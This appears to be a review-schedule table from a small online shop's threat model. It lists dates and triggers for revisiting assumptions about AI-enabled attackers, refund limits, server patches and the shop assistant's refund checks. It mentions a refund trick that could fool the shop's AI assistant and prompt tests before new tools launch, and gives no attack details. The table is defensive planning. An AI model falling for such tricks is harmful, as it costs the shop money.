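| December 2026 | What AI lets a novice do | Add anything that open-weight models have done in tests since July |
| 31 January 2027 | The daily refund limit | Lower it again after the Christmas returns |
| April 2027, or four months after the newest tests if that is earlier | What AI lets a novice do, and the limited test | Update the assumption, then repeat the test with current models |
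| July 2027 | Entry routes, number of attempts and share of alarms that were real | Replace the invented figures with the shop's own |
| December 2027 | The whole threat model | Rewrite it, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong |
| Someone publishes an exploit for software on the server | Whether the shop is exposed | Install the fix the same day, or disconnect the server |
| The same refund trick works on two accounts | The assistant's refund checks | Stop automatic refunds within the hour |
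| An open-weight model matches a restricted one in cyber tests | The abilities left out of the skill assumption | Revise it within a week |
| An intruder is still trying after several days of failure | Whether the attack is targeted | Get expert help that week |
| The assistant is about to get a new tool, key or skill | The most that one success could cost | Repeat the prompt tests before launch |
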